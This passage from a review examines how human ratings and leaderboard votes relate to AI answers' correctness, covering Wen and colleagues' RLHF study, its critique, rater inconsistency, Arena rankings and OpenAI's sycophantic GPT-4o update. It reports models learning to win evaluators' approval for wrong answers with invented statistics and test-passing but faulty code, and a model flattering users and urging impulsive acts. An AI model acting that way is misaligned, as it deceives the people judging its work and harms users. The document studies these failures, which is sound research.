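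|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| True accuracy | hardly changed (about 52% → 50%) | hardly changed | hardly changed (about 35% before) |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved 59% more of the wrong answers about passages and 62% more of the wrong programs. The researchers calculated these rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase.

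Even before the model was trained, evaluators correctly judged only 57% to 59% of its answers to the passage questions, compared with 50% for guessing. After it was trained on the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing, partly because an "unsure" verdict on a correct answer counted as an error.

That setting has another odd feature. Write c for the model's accuracy and t for the share of correct answers that evaluators approve. Errors on wrong answers add equally to approval and to the error rate, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other:

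approval − error rate = c · (2t − 1)

If accuracy stayed at 50%, the approval rate minus the evaluators' error rate equals t − ½, where t is the share of correct answers they approved. Approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, so t must have fallen by 9.6 points. Evaluators therefore seem to have approved fewer correct answers as well as more wrong ones, whereas a model that had only become more persuasive should have raised approval of both.

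Lack of effort does not explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passage questions for both the original and the trained model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and nine of the ten programmers. The programming result is the least statistically certain, with a p-value of 0.049.

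In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models directly for correct answers. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. For the passage questions, training improved the model's choice of answers but not its explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who tracked only approval would have missed the improvement. Similarly, the preference measures in RealHumanEval did not reflect the time that programmers saved with the larger CodeLlama model.

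### How wrong answers became convincing

Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence about the passages, but the trained model's was more believable. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported its wrong answer with made-up economic statistics. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

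The trained model was also better at choosing real passages to quote. In one science-fiction story, the Belphins are robots, but both versions of the model argued that they are an alien race. The evaluator who saw the starting model's quotation noticed that it did not rule out robots, while the one who saw the trained model's argument thought it provided the evidence needed. In other cases, the starting model argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which evaluators easily caught, while the trained model stayed consistent.

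In programming, training taught the model to write programs that pass the kind of test people write. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was completely sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had more complicated branching and fewer of the helper functions that make code easier to follow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs tended to pass. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

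Several of these changes would improve a correct answer. People want consistent arguments and code without obvious bugs, so it is reasonable for raters to reward them. But evaluators had been using inconsistency and careless mistakes as signs of a wrong answer, and training removed those signs without removing the underlying errors. Invented statistics, by contrast, have no value to the reader even when the chosen option is right.

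None of this requires an intent to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified deliberately planted bad code in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on theirs. One possible reason is that the model's internal activity contained no correct answer that its output concealed. The re-examination of its training makes this more plausible for the passage questions, because the model could rarely have worked out the answer.

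### Training without the story

Chandna and colleagues planned to build on the study and first reran its code for the passage questions with the general reward. Reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always picks B is right half the time, no matter how much its arguments improve.

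The code cut every passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was necessary because Llama 2, the model being trained, can process at most 4,096 tokens, but that limit allowed much longer passages. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

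According to the formula derived earlier, training raises accuracy in proportion to the correlation between reward and accuracy. Without access to the passage, a reward model's scores can correlate only weakly with accuracy. The reward model can still reward answers for sounding convincing, so a model trained on it will learn little beyond how to sound convincing.

The critics then corrected the setup. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and asked the model to reason before choosing an option instead of choosing first and then defending its choice. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to describe a system that marks which quotations appear word for word in the story, which would make invented quotations earn less reward. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased.

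To separate the causes, they also trained the new model with the new instructions but went back to the shortened passages and the reward model without the story.

| | Shortened passage, none for the reward model | Full passage for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | Reward rose, accuracy slipped from about 52% to 50% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as reward rose | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

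The right-hand column shows that access to the story made a large difference to what the model learned. But the critics also attribute the rise in reward at the expense of accuracy entirely to the missing text, and their own results don't support this. With the newer model and instructions, that pattern had already disappeared while the text was still missing, so the change of model or instructions must have mattered too. The critics did not test these two changes separately.

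The critics' definition of the problem is also narrower than the original claim, because it requires accuracy to fall as reward rises. A model whose reward rose while its accuracy stayed the same could still mislead evaluators in the way Wen and colleagues describe. The critics did not ask people to judge any of the new answers, so it is unknown whether approval of wrong answers rose in the repaired runs.

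The critics retrained a model in only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight specialised processors, which was a lot for an academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same fault, because it was also trained without the story. For programming they found a milder problem. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

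### The reply, and what survives

The original team replied that it had deliberately used flawed reward models to see how a model behaves under weak supervision, and that it had never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive people. It used a reward model without access to the article to imitate real raters, who rarely have time to check a long text. The team added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories do.

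The comparison with busy raters is partly fair, since people often judge answers without checking the source. But the study's own evaluators had three minutes with the passage. Judges in the earlier experiments that the team cites as precedent for hiding the text had other help, such as opposing arguments or a tool that verified quotations. The behaviour of raters also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The paper describes its training as standard practice and doesn't mention these choices, so readers could not have known how little information either model had.

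The evaluators' verdicts are still good evidence, because the critique concerns the training and the evaluators had the full passage when they judged the answers. They approved many more of the trained model's wrong answers, so a model's writing can change in ways that mislead careful, paid people who are short of time, even if its accuracy stays the same. Developers who rely on quick human checks should worry about that, whatever caused the change.

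The study gives much weaker support to the claim that ordinary RLHF causes such a change in question answering. In the one setting that anyone has repaired, training made the model considerably more accurate, so although it might still argue persuasively for wrong answers, it would give fewer of them. In the original general-reward setting, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved rose from about 22% to 35%. If evaluators approved 70% of the repaired model's wrong answers, that share would be about 20%, slightly lower than before the original training.

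The programming result is less weakened, but it rests on ten evaluators, and the reward came from automatic tests instead of ratings. It therefore shows the risk of weak verifiable rewards as much as the limits of human judgement. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests, and people who check its work with easy tests of their own will not notice what the code fails to do.

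### Confident tone

In an earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in assertive answers, and their overall quality scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback made models' answers disproportionately assertive.

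The models in that study are now several generations old, so it is weak evidence of how assertive current assistants are. The finding about readers should stay relevant for longer, because it depends on how people read and how much they already know about the subject.

When raters favor a confident tone, much of the effect of training can go toward tone instead of correctness, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose raters give confidence twice as much weight as correctness, and these are uncorrelated and vary equally. The reward then has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with correctness. Raising the reward by one standard deviation improves correctness by 0.45 standard deviations and raises confidence by 0.89. If a confident tone also hides errors, the next group of raters will find them harder to spot.

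Wen and colleagues cite this study, along with research on people's approval of wordy and sycophantic answers, to explain why they expected training to exploit evaluators. Those biases are consistent enough for a reward model to learn. People's judgements can also vary from one occasion to the next, which affects training differently.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of conversations with language models, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The reply was an ordinary greeting and an offer to help. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use such cases to argue that some ratings express no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording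 can change their answers.

The paper also examines PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, on a scale of 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for the same thing.

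Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is not the random kind, which would mostly average out in training. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

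However, the measure can class careful raters as unreliable, because requests that share a theme can differ greatly in harm. A careful rater might give 5 to a question about where a famous executive went to college and 90 to a request for a stranger's home address. Both concern privacy, so someone who rated every privacy request at 90 would count as more consistent. This may explain part of the link between consistency and severity, and removing these careful raters would make the data worse.

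The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. For each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. In an appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. If PluriHarms contains 150 requests, 17 changes would be 11% and the two counts together would be 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may include changes from both filters, even though they are opposites. Close votes among five people can also change by chance, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many verdicts changed for that reason.

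The study concerns opinions about how harmful requests are, which have no outcome label, so it shows that ratings can be unstable but not that they favor answers that don't work. According to the paper, people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and it does not establish whether filtering improves a reward model. Its most practical suggestion is to show raters 5% to 8% of their items a second time. A developer could then estimate how much of the disagreement between ratings and outcomes comes from raters' inconsistency. None of the studies of plans, code or vocabulary could estimate this.

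### Satisfaction with true answers, false answers and refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether people are about as satisfied with false answers as with true ones, as they would be if ratings were mostly noise and style. Each of the 599 participants, all in the United States, read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were correct. The researchers had also asked the models to write false answers to the same questions in a similar style. Most participants also saw two or four refusals, in which the AI said it was unable to answer. Each participant saw only one kind of response to each question.

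Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones. In the group that saw no refusals, average satisfaction was 3.38, which implies about 3.75 for correct answers and 3.0 for false ones. Refusals without an explanation scored about 1.2.

Participants rated true answers higher than false ones even when the style was much the same, so ratings carry some information about truth. The standard deviation of satisfaction across all responses was 1.4. If it were also 1.4 within true answers and within false answers, a randomly chosen true answer would score higher than a randomly chosen false one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties on the five-point scale. The spread within each group is probably smaller, which would raise this figure. In either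 case, participants could distinguish true answers from false ones somewhat better than Wen and colleagues' evaluators could before training, perhaps because the questions were general and did not require reading a long passage.

Nahar and colleagues stress that people preferred false answers to refusals despite recognising that the false answers were less accurate. But participants recognised this only partly, since they rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of five (the average across true and false answers was 3.50, with a gap of 0.82 between them). Many must have believed some of what they read, and people are naturally more satisfied with an answer that seems fairly accurate than with no answer. To show that people want answers they know to be false, the researchers would need to compare refusals with only the false answers that participants rated as inaccurate.

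A reward based on these ratings would train a model to guess. A false answer earned about 3.0, while a refusal earned at most 1.9, even with an explanation. A model would therefore score higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong than by refusing. But a refusal is often better for a user who might act on the answer, since she can then look elsewhere.

These refusals were unusually hard to justify, though, because the questions all had known answers and the participants did not need the information or stand to lose anything from a mistake. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together might appreciate an admission of uncertainty more. The study also did not measure what participants believed or did afterwards, so it relates satisfaction to whether the answer was true, not to any later success.

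Explaining a refusal, for instance by saying the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 among participants who saw two refusals. Among those who saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet at the end of the session, participants who had seen refusals rated the AI as a whole about as highly as those who had seen none. Ratings of single answers, the kind developers usually collect for RLHF, may therefore overstate how much refusals hurt an assistant's reputation.

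## Public leaderboards built from users' votes

Nahar and colleagues found that people were somewhat more satisfied with true answers than with false ones. A public leaderboard combines thousands of such judgements for each model, so random mistakes have little effect on its rating. But a taste that voters share raises the rating of every model whose answers suit it.

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023. They later renamed it LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

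### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the website chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Hiding the names matters because Morabito and colleagues found that a flattering description of a model raises people's ratings of it.

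Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how the website turns these votes into a ranking. It fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each language model, rather than each answer, has a score. Arena publishes the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If model A has Δ more points than model B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

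A model with a lead of 100 points should therefore win 64% of the time. A lead of 50 points gives 57%, and a lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, which is hardly better than a coin flip. (Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model.)

Because small leads mean little, Arena calculates a confidence interval for each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. To narrow the intervals quickly, the website shows pairs of models more often when their results are still uncertain, then reweights the votes so that this doesn't distort the scores.

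### What a voter can check

Most visitors vote based on what they have read. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, and answers averaged 269 tokens, or about 200 words. Visitors could cook a recipe or run code before voting, but the website doesn't record whether they did or whether the answer worked. A vote is therefore usually a prediction that an answer would help, like people's choices between plans before they followed one.

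Some visitors have no task that an answer could help with. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting. The answers to these often barely differed, but visitors chose a winner 79% of the time. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular test of language models. Together, these prompts make up less than 1% of the data, so they can't have moved the ratings much. The share of prompts about programming or AI, about 30%, matters more, because a model that suits developers will do better on Arena than it would with a more typical group of users.

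### Length, formatting and citations

In 2025 Arena ran a separate leaderboard for models that search the web. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 of its votes by adding features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. Voters tended to prefer longer answers. If two answers were otherwise equal, one that was a unit longer on the study's normalised scale would win about 58% of the time. The effect was less than half as large for simple factual questions.

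Voters also preferred answers with more citations. To see whether citation quality mattered, the researchers had a language model check each cited page in about 800 conversations against the claim it was meant to support. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so one more unit of either would raise an evenly matched answer's chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

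A voter would have to open the cited page to tell a supporting citation from an irrelevant one, and these results suggest that few did. But the study is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress. An answer with many citations also tends to make many specific claims, and voters may have liked the detail rather than the links. An experiment that showed people the same answer with supporting, irrelevant or no citations would separate these explanations.

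In another part of the study, the researchers entered two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena, one with web search and one without, and hid the search version's citations. Voters had no significant preference overall, but for factual questions they preferred the version that could search (p = 0.012). Miroyan and colleagues attribute this to its more precise dates, names and statistics. Voters can therefore favor better information even when they see no sources, although precise figures can also impress voters who haven't checked them.

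Arena has a correction for some of these tastes, called style control. As Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, explain, it adds length and formatting to each comparison. In simplified form,

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + w · (style of A − style of B)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores, and w is the weight that voters seem to give to a style feature, such as length or the number of headings. The fit estimates the scores and weights together. The corrected scores predict how often each model would win if both wrote answers of the same length and format. When Arena introduced the correction in August 2024, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

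Style control can correct too much or too little. If a model's answers are longer because they contain a necessary step, the correction may remove some of the credit for that step. It also doesn't adjust for unmeasured features, such as a confident tone or invented statistics. The corrected scores still don't measure task success, because they come from the same votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, which put it in second place, or fifth with style control. The experimental version, which was not the one people could download, wrote long, chatty answers with many emoji. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. When Arena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

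The two versions shared a name and presumably most of their training, so the 30-place difference suggests that a developer can gain many votes by changing how a model talks. Style control accounted for only three of those places, although the features it counts were among the obvious differences. Tone, emoji or real differences in quality could explain the rest. The episode shows that Meta's advertised rank described a different product. It does not show that voters chose the less useful model, because Arena did not measure which version helped people more.

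### Private testing before release

Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names, so Meta could pick a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, used this private testing heavily. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, a company that tested ten variants and published only the best could gain about 100 points.

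Arena replied that private testing was open to every developer under a public policy, and that submitting more variants than rivals do is not unfair to them. It also disputed the simulation and said that votes cast after a model's release soon correct a score that was too high by luck.

The advantage of picking the highest-scoring of ten variants comes partly from luck and partly from real differences in how much voters like them. Among ten draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the variants were equally good and each score had a random error of 10 points, the best would seem about 15 points better than it was, and that lead would disappear with new votes. If the variants really differed in how much voters liked them, with a standard deviation of 65 points, the best would be about 100 points above average, and that lead would remain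 after new votes.

Whether such a gain is fair to other companies is a separate question from whether votes measure helpfulness. Private testing would favour companies that could afford many variants even if votes measured helpfulness perfectly, but users would then get a more helpful model. If votes measured only charm, the leaderboard would be a poor guide to helpfulness even if every company submitted one model. As with reward models, how much helpfulness a company gains by selecting a variant for its votes depends on how closely votes correlate with helpfulness, and equal access to testing would not change that correlation.

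### Agreement with experts

Chiang and colleagues report good agreement between visitors' votes and experts' judgements. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge 160 comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with each of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. Visitors agreed with them on 73% to 83% of pairs. The students agreed with one another more often, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

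50% is the wrong baseline for these figures, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons. It won 81.2% of visitors' votes against Llama-2-13B and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two people voting at random at those rates would both choose GPT-4-Turbo in 72.6% of comparisons and Llama in 2.0%, so they would agree 74.6% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for the other pairings.

| Who is compared | Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Actual agreement | Expected from win rates alone |
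|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Visitors and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| The two experts | Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| The two experts | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 75.6% |

On average, visitors agreed with experts on about 77% of pairs, against an expected 71%. The exact difference depends on how the study counted ties, but it is small. Much of the agreement therefore comes from visitors and experts both usually preferring the stronger model. This supports using votes to rank models, as a leaderboard does, and visitors and both experts did put GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the other two. It is weaker evidence that a single vote identifies the better of two answers.

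For Search Arena, Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 pairs and found that, excluding ties, they agreed with users 68% of the time. They see this as a sign that users were not voting at random, and note that only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what she wanted. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the experts not knowing what users wanted, rather than from users' mistakes.

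### Agreement with right answers

Maths questions allow a stricter test because their answers can be checked. Jung and colleagues selected 2,773 Arena prompts that they considered maths problems with a definite solution. They had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark the answers, and kept the 2,143 answer pairs on which both agreed. They report a rank correlation of 0.71 between correctness and preference. They don't specify what was ranked, but the figure must describe whole models. It is too high for individual answers, because in most pairs both answers were right or both were wrong. If so, in about three quarters of pairs of models, the model that voters prefer for maths is also the more accurate one.

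When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. They did better than the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study did with long passages, although the voters had asked the questions themselves and some may have known the solution. Voters made mistakes on complicated formulas and on precise calculations, such as taxes, discounts and square roots.

Among the studies discussed here, these results are the newest direct comparison of Arena votes with correct answers, but the markers were language models, which can share the same mistakes. The correlation also covers only votes on maths prompts, so it doesn't show that the overall leaderboard, which includes votes on poems and travel advice, predicts accuracy equally well.

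### Why votes separate strong from weak but not good from good

Only 23% of the 2,143 maths pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, so correctness could have decided at most about 490 votes. In another 67%, both answers were right, and voters still chose a winner 56% of the time, which makes about 800 votes. Accuracy therefore could not have decided most of the votes that separated the models on these questions.

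Suppose model A solves 95% of problems and voters choose a right answer over a wrong one 74% of the time. When both answers are right, voters pick a winner 56% of the time, and in 60% of those cases they pick A's rival because they like its style. The table shows the outcome of 100 comparisons, assuming the models' errors are independent and ignoring pairs in which both are wrong.

| | Rival solves 40% | Rival solves 90% |
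|---|---|---|
| Pairs with exactly one right answer | 59 | 14 |
| A's lead in votes from those pairs | +26 | +2 |
| Pairs with two right answers | 38 | 86 |
| A's lead in votes from those pairs | −4 | −10 |
| A's share of all votes for a winner | 64% | 44% |

A is more accurate than both rivals. With ties counted as half a win for each model, the same voters with the same tastes correctly place A about 80 points above the weak rival but wrongly place it about 25 points below the strong one. More votes would not correct Arena's ranking, only reduce the statistical uncertainty around it. The same problem arose with the pairs of competent plans.

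As models improve, more pairs will contain two right answers. These votes date from mid-2025, so the share of such pairs has probably grown, at least for questions of the same difficulty. Visitors could offset this by asking harder questions, but they would also find the answers harder to check.

A vote between two right answers can still be useful, since a clearer explanation can help a student more. Jung and colleagues found that half of the answers that won such votes were concise and nearly half were elaborate, so voters did not all want the same style. The model that voters liked best for maths, MiniMax-M1, ranked 19th overall but fourth for accuracy on these problems. Votes can't show whether it was popular because its explanations teach well or only because they look good.

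### Whether one score per model is enough

Giving each model a single score implies that odds multiply. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. Bakshi and colleagues tested this rule on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for related models. Based on their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

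The error in predicted win rates can be expressed as a multiplier on the log-odds. For different versions of one model the multiplier was 1.37, which turns a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%. It was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Near-copies also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated models. A likely explanation is that two similar answers differ in only a few details, so voters either see no difference or agree about which is better. Similarity in the answers' wording predicted the effect better than similarity in their meaning.

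The correction hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. On the main dataset, no model moved by more than 8 points. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. According to the paper's simulations, the company would do better to collect about 260 direct votes between the two versions, which would give the win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

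Voters can tell similar models apart fairly consistently, but this consistency shows only that they share a preference. In the example with two accurate models, voters consistently preferred the style of the less accurate one, which put it ahead.

### Users who want different things

A single ranking also may not suit every user, because the order of models changes with the task. Jung and colleagues sorted prompts into 53 categories and compared each category's ranking with the overall one. The correlation was above 0.93 for server and storage questions, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for someone choosing a model to clean up spreadsheets, even if every vote had perfectly measured how much a model helped.

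*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that votes between pairs of models may not reveal a division among users. In one population in its example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them from f to a. A second population has more varied tastes, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Both populations produce the same results in every head-to-head comparison, so Arena's method gives both the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f. The top three models include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of users like least.

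Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose a condition called local stability. For every k, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any given model outside the top k to every model in it. The ranking for the first population breaks this condition at k = 3, since 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. The researchers' method asks each user for several comparisons, chosen according to her earlier answers, and guarantees a ranking within a constant factor of the condition.

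They also simulated a population from Arena data by treating each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users with similar tastes. When tastes within each group were very similar, Arena's method broke the condition for the top four and top five models. When tastes were somewhat more varied, it broke the condition for the top five, and when they varied a great deal, it met the condition. The simulation assumes that people who ask about different subjects want different models. It therefore shows that the problem can occur with realistic rankings, but not how many real users it affects. The proposed ranking would represent more people's preferences, but it wouldn't show whether the models they prefer help them.

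### The French government's arena

The French government runs a similar website, compar:IA, mainly to collect preference data in French. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 250,000 votes (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). The website has published a Bradley–Terry ranking since November 2025. Its creators say the ranking reflects users' relative preferences, not performance on particular tasks, and is meant to be exploratory and educational rather than a formal benchmark.

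Most arenas share several limitations. Users choose to take part and tend to be interested in AI already. They may come to test the models rather than to get something done, which leads to shorter and simpler prompts. Some may not read both answers before voting. Voters may prefer an answer that is longer, sounds more confident or conversational, or uses more emoji, even when its information is no better. A slow model may also lose votes because of the wait.

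The site's approach to privacy limits the ranking in two more ways. Because the site may publish any prompt, people avoid asking about confidential work, so law, healthcare and company decisions are poorly represented. It also collects no information about users' age, profession or education, so its creators can't tell whether a result reflects French speakers in general or, for example, the many school classes that use the site. A French hospital or ministry would therefore learn little from the ranking about which model suits its work.

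### Votes on websites people could try

Arena also runs Code Arena, where a visitor asks for a website or game, two anonymous models each build one, and the visitor can try both before voting. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected 6,858 such votes from July 2026 and released 6,390 of them. They kept only votes by people who had spent between one and ten minutes with the finished sites before voting, with a median of 188 seconds.

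These votes should be closer to task success than votes on text, because a visitor who clicks a dead button learns something she couldn't have learned from reading. But the recorded time, about three minutes for two sites, runs from the model's last message to the vote, so it includes any time the visitor spent looking at the page or doing something else. It is also too short to reveal that a budgeting tool loses its data overnight. The researchers note that a site can look better than its rival and still be broken.

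One of their experiments suggests how much of a vote depends on appearance. They had an AI agent play 3,327 pairs of games and trained reward models to predict people's votes from recordings of the play, without the code. The reward models correctly predicted 64.4% of votes from only the opening image of each game and 69.3% from the full recordings, so the opening image alone gave them about three quarters of their advantage over guessing. Voters may still have considered how the games played, since a developer or model that makes an attractive opening screen may also make a better game. The agent may also have missed faults that people found, since predictions were less accurate with recordings from a weaker agent.

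Chi and colleagues also compiled 412 requirements for other games, such as the player being able to stand on platforms, and had people check whether each was met. The requirements came from users' complaints in another part of Arena, so they can't show whether voters choose the site that meets more of them. The researchers' automatic checker judged these requirements correctly 81.6% of the time. Running it on the pairs with votes could give a first estimate of how often people prefer the site that works better.

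Chi and colleagues trained two reward models to predict the same votes, one from a site's code and the other from recordings of an agent using the site. They then used each to train a copy of the same small language model, with the same penalties for sites that failed to load. The copy trained with the recording-based reward produced sites that built successfully 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the copy trained with the code-based reward, and it wrote 35.7% less code.

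## Agreeable assistants and user approval

Companies also collect ratings from users, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what went wrong.

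### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better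 use of memory and fresher data.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed good test results against the testers' impressions and released the model because users had liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

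The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more and do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended, so their doubts gave the company information that the user ratings could not provide.

OpenAI can establish from its own records which signals it added, what the tests showed and why it went ahead, but it is less certain about the cause of the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither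 account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

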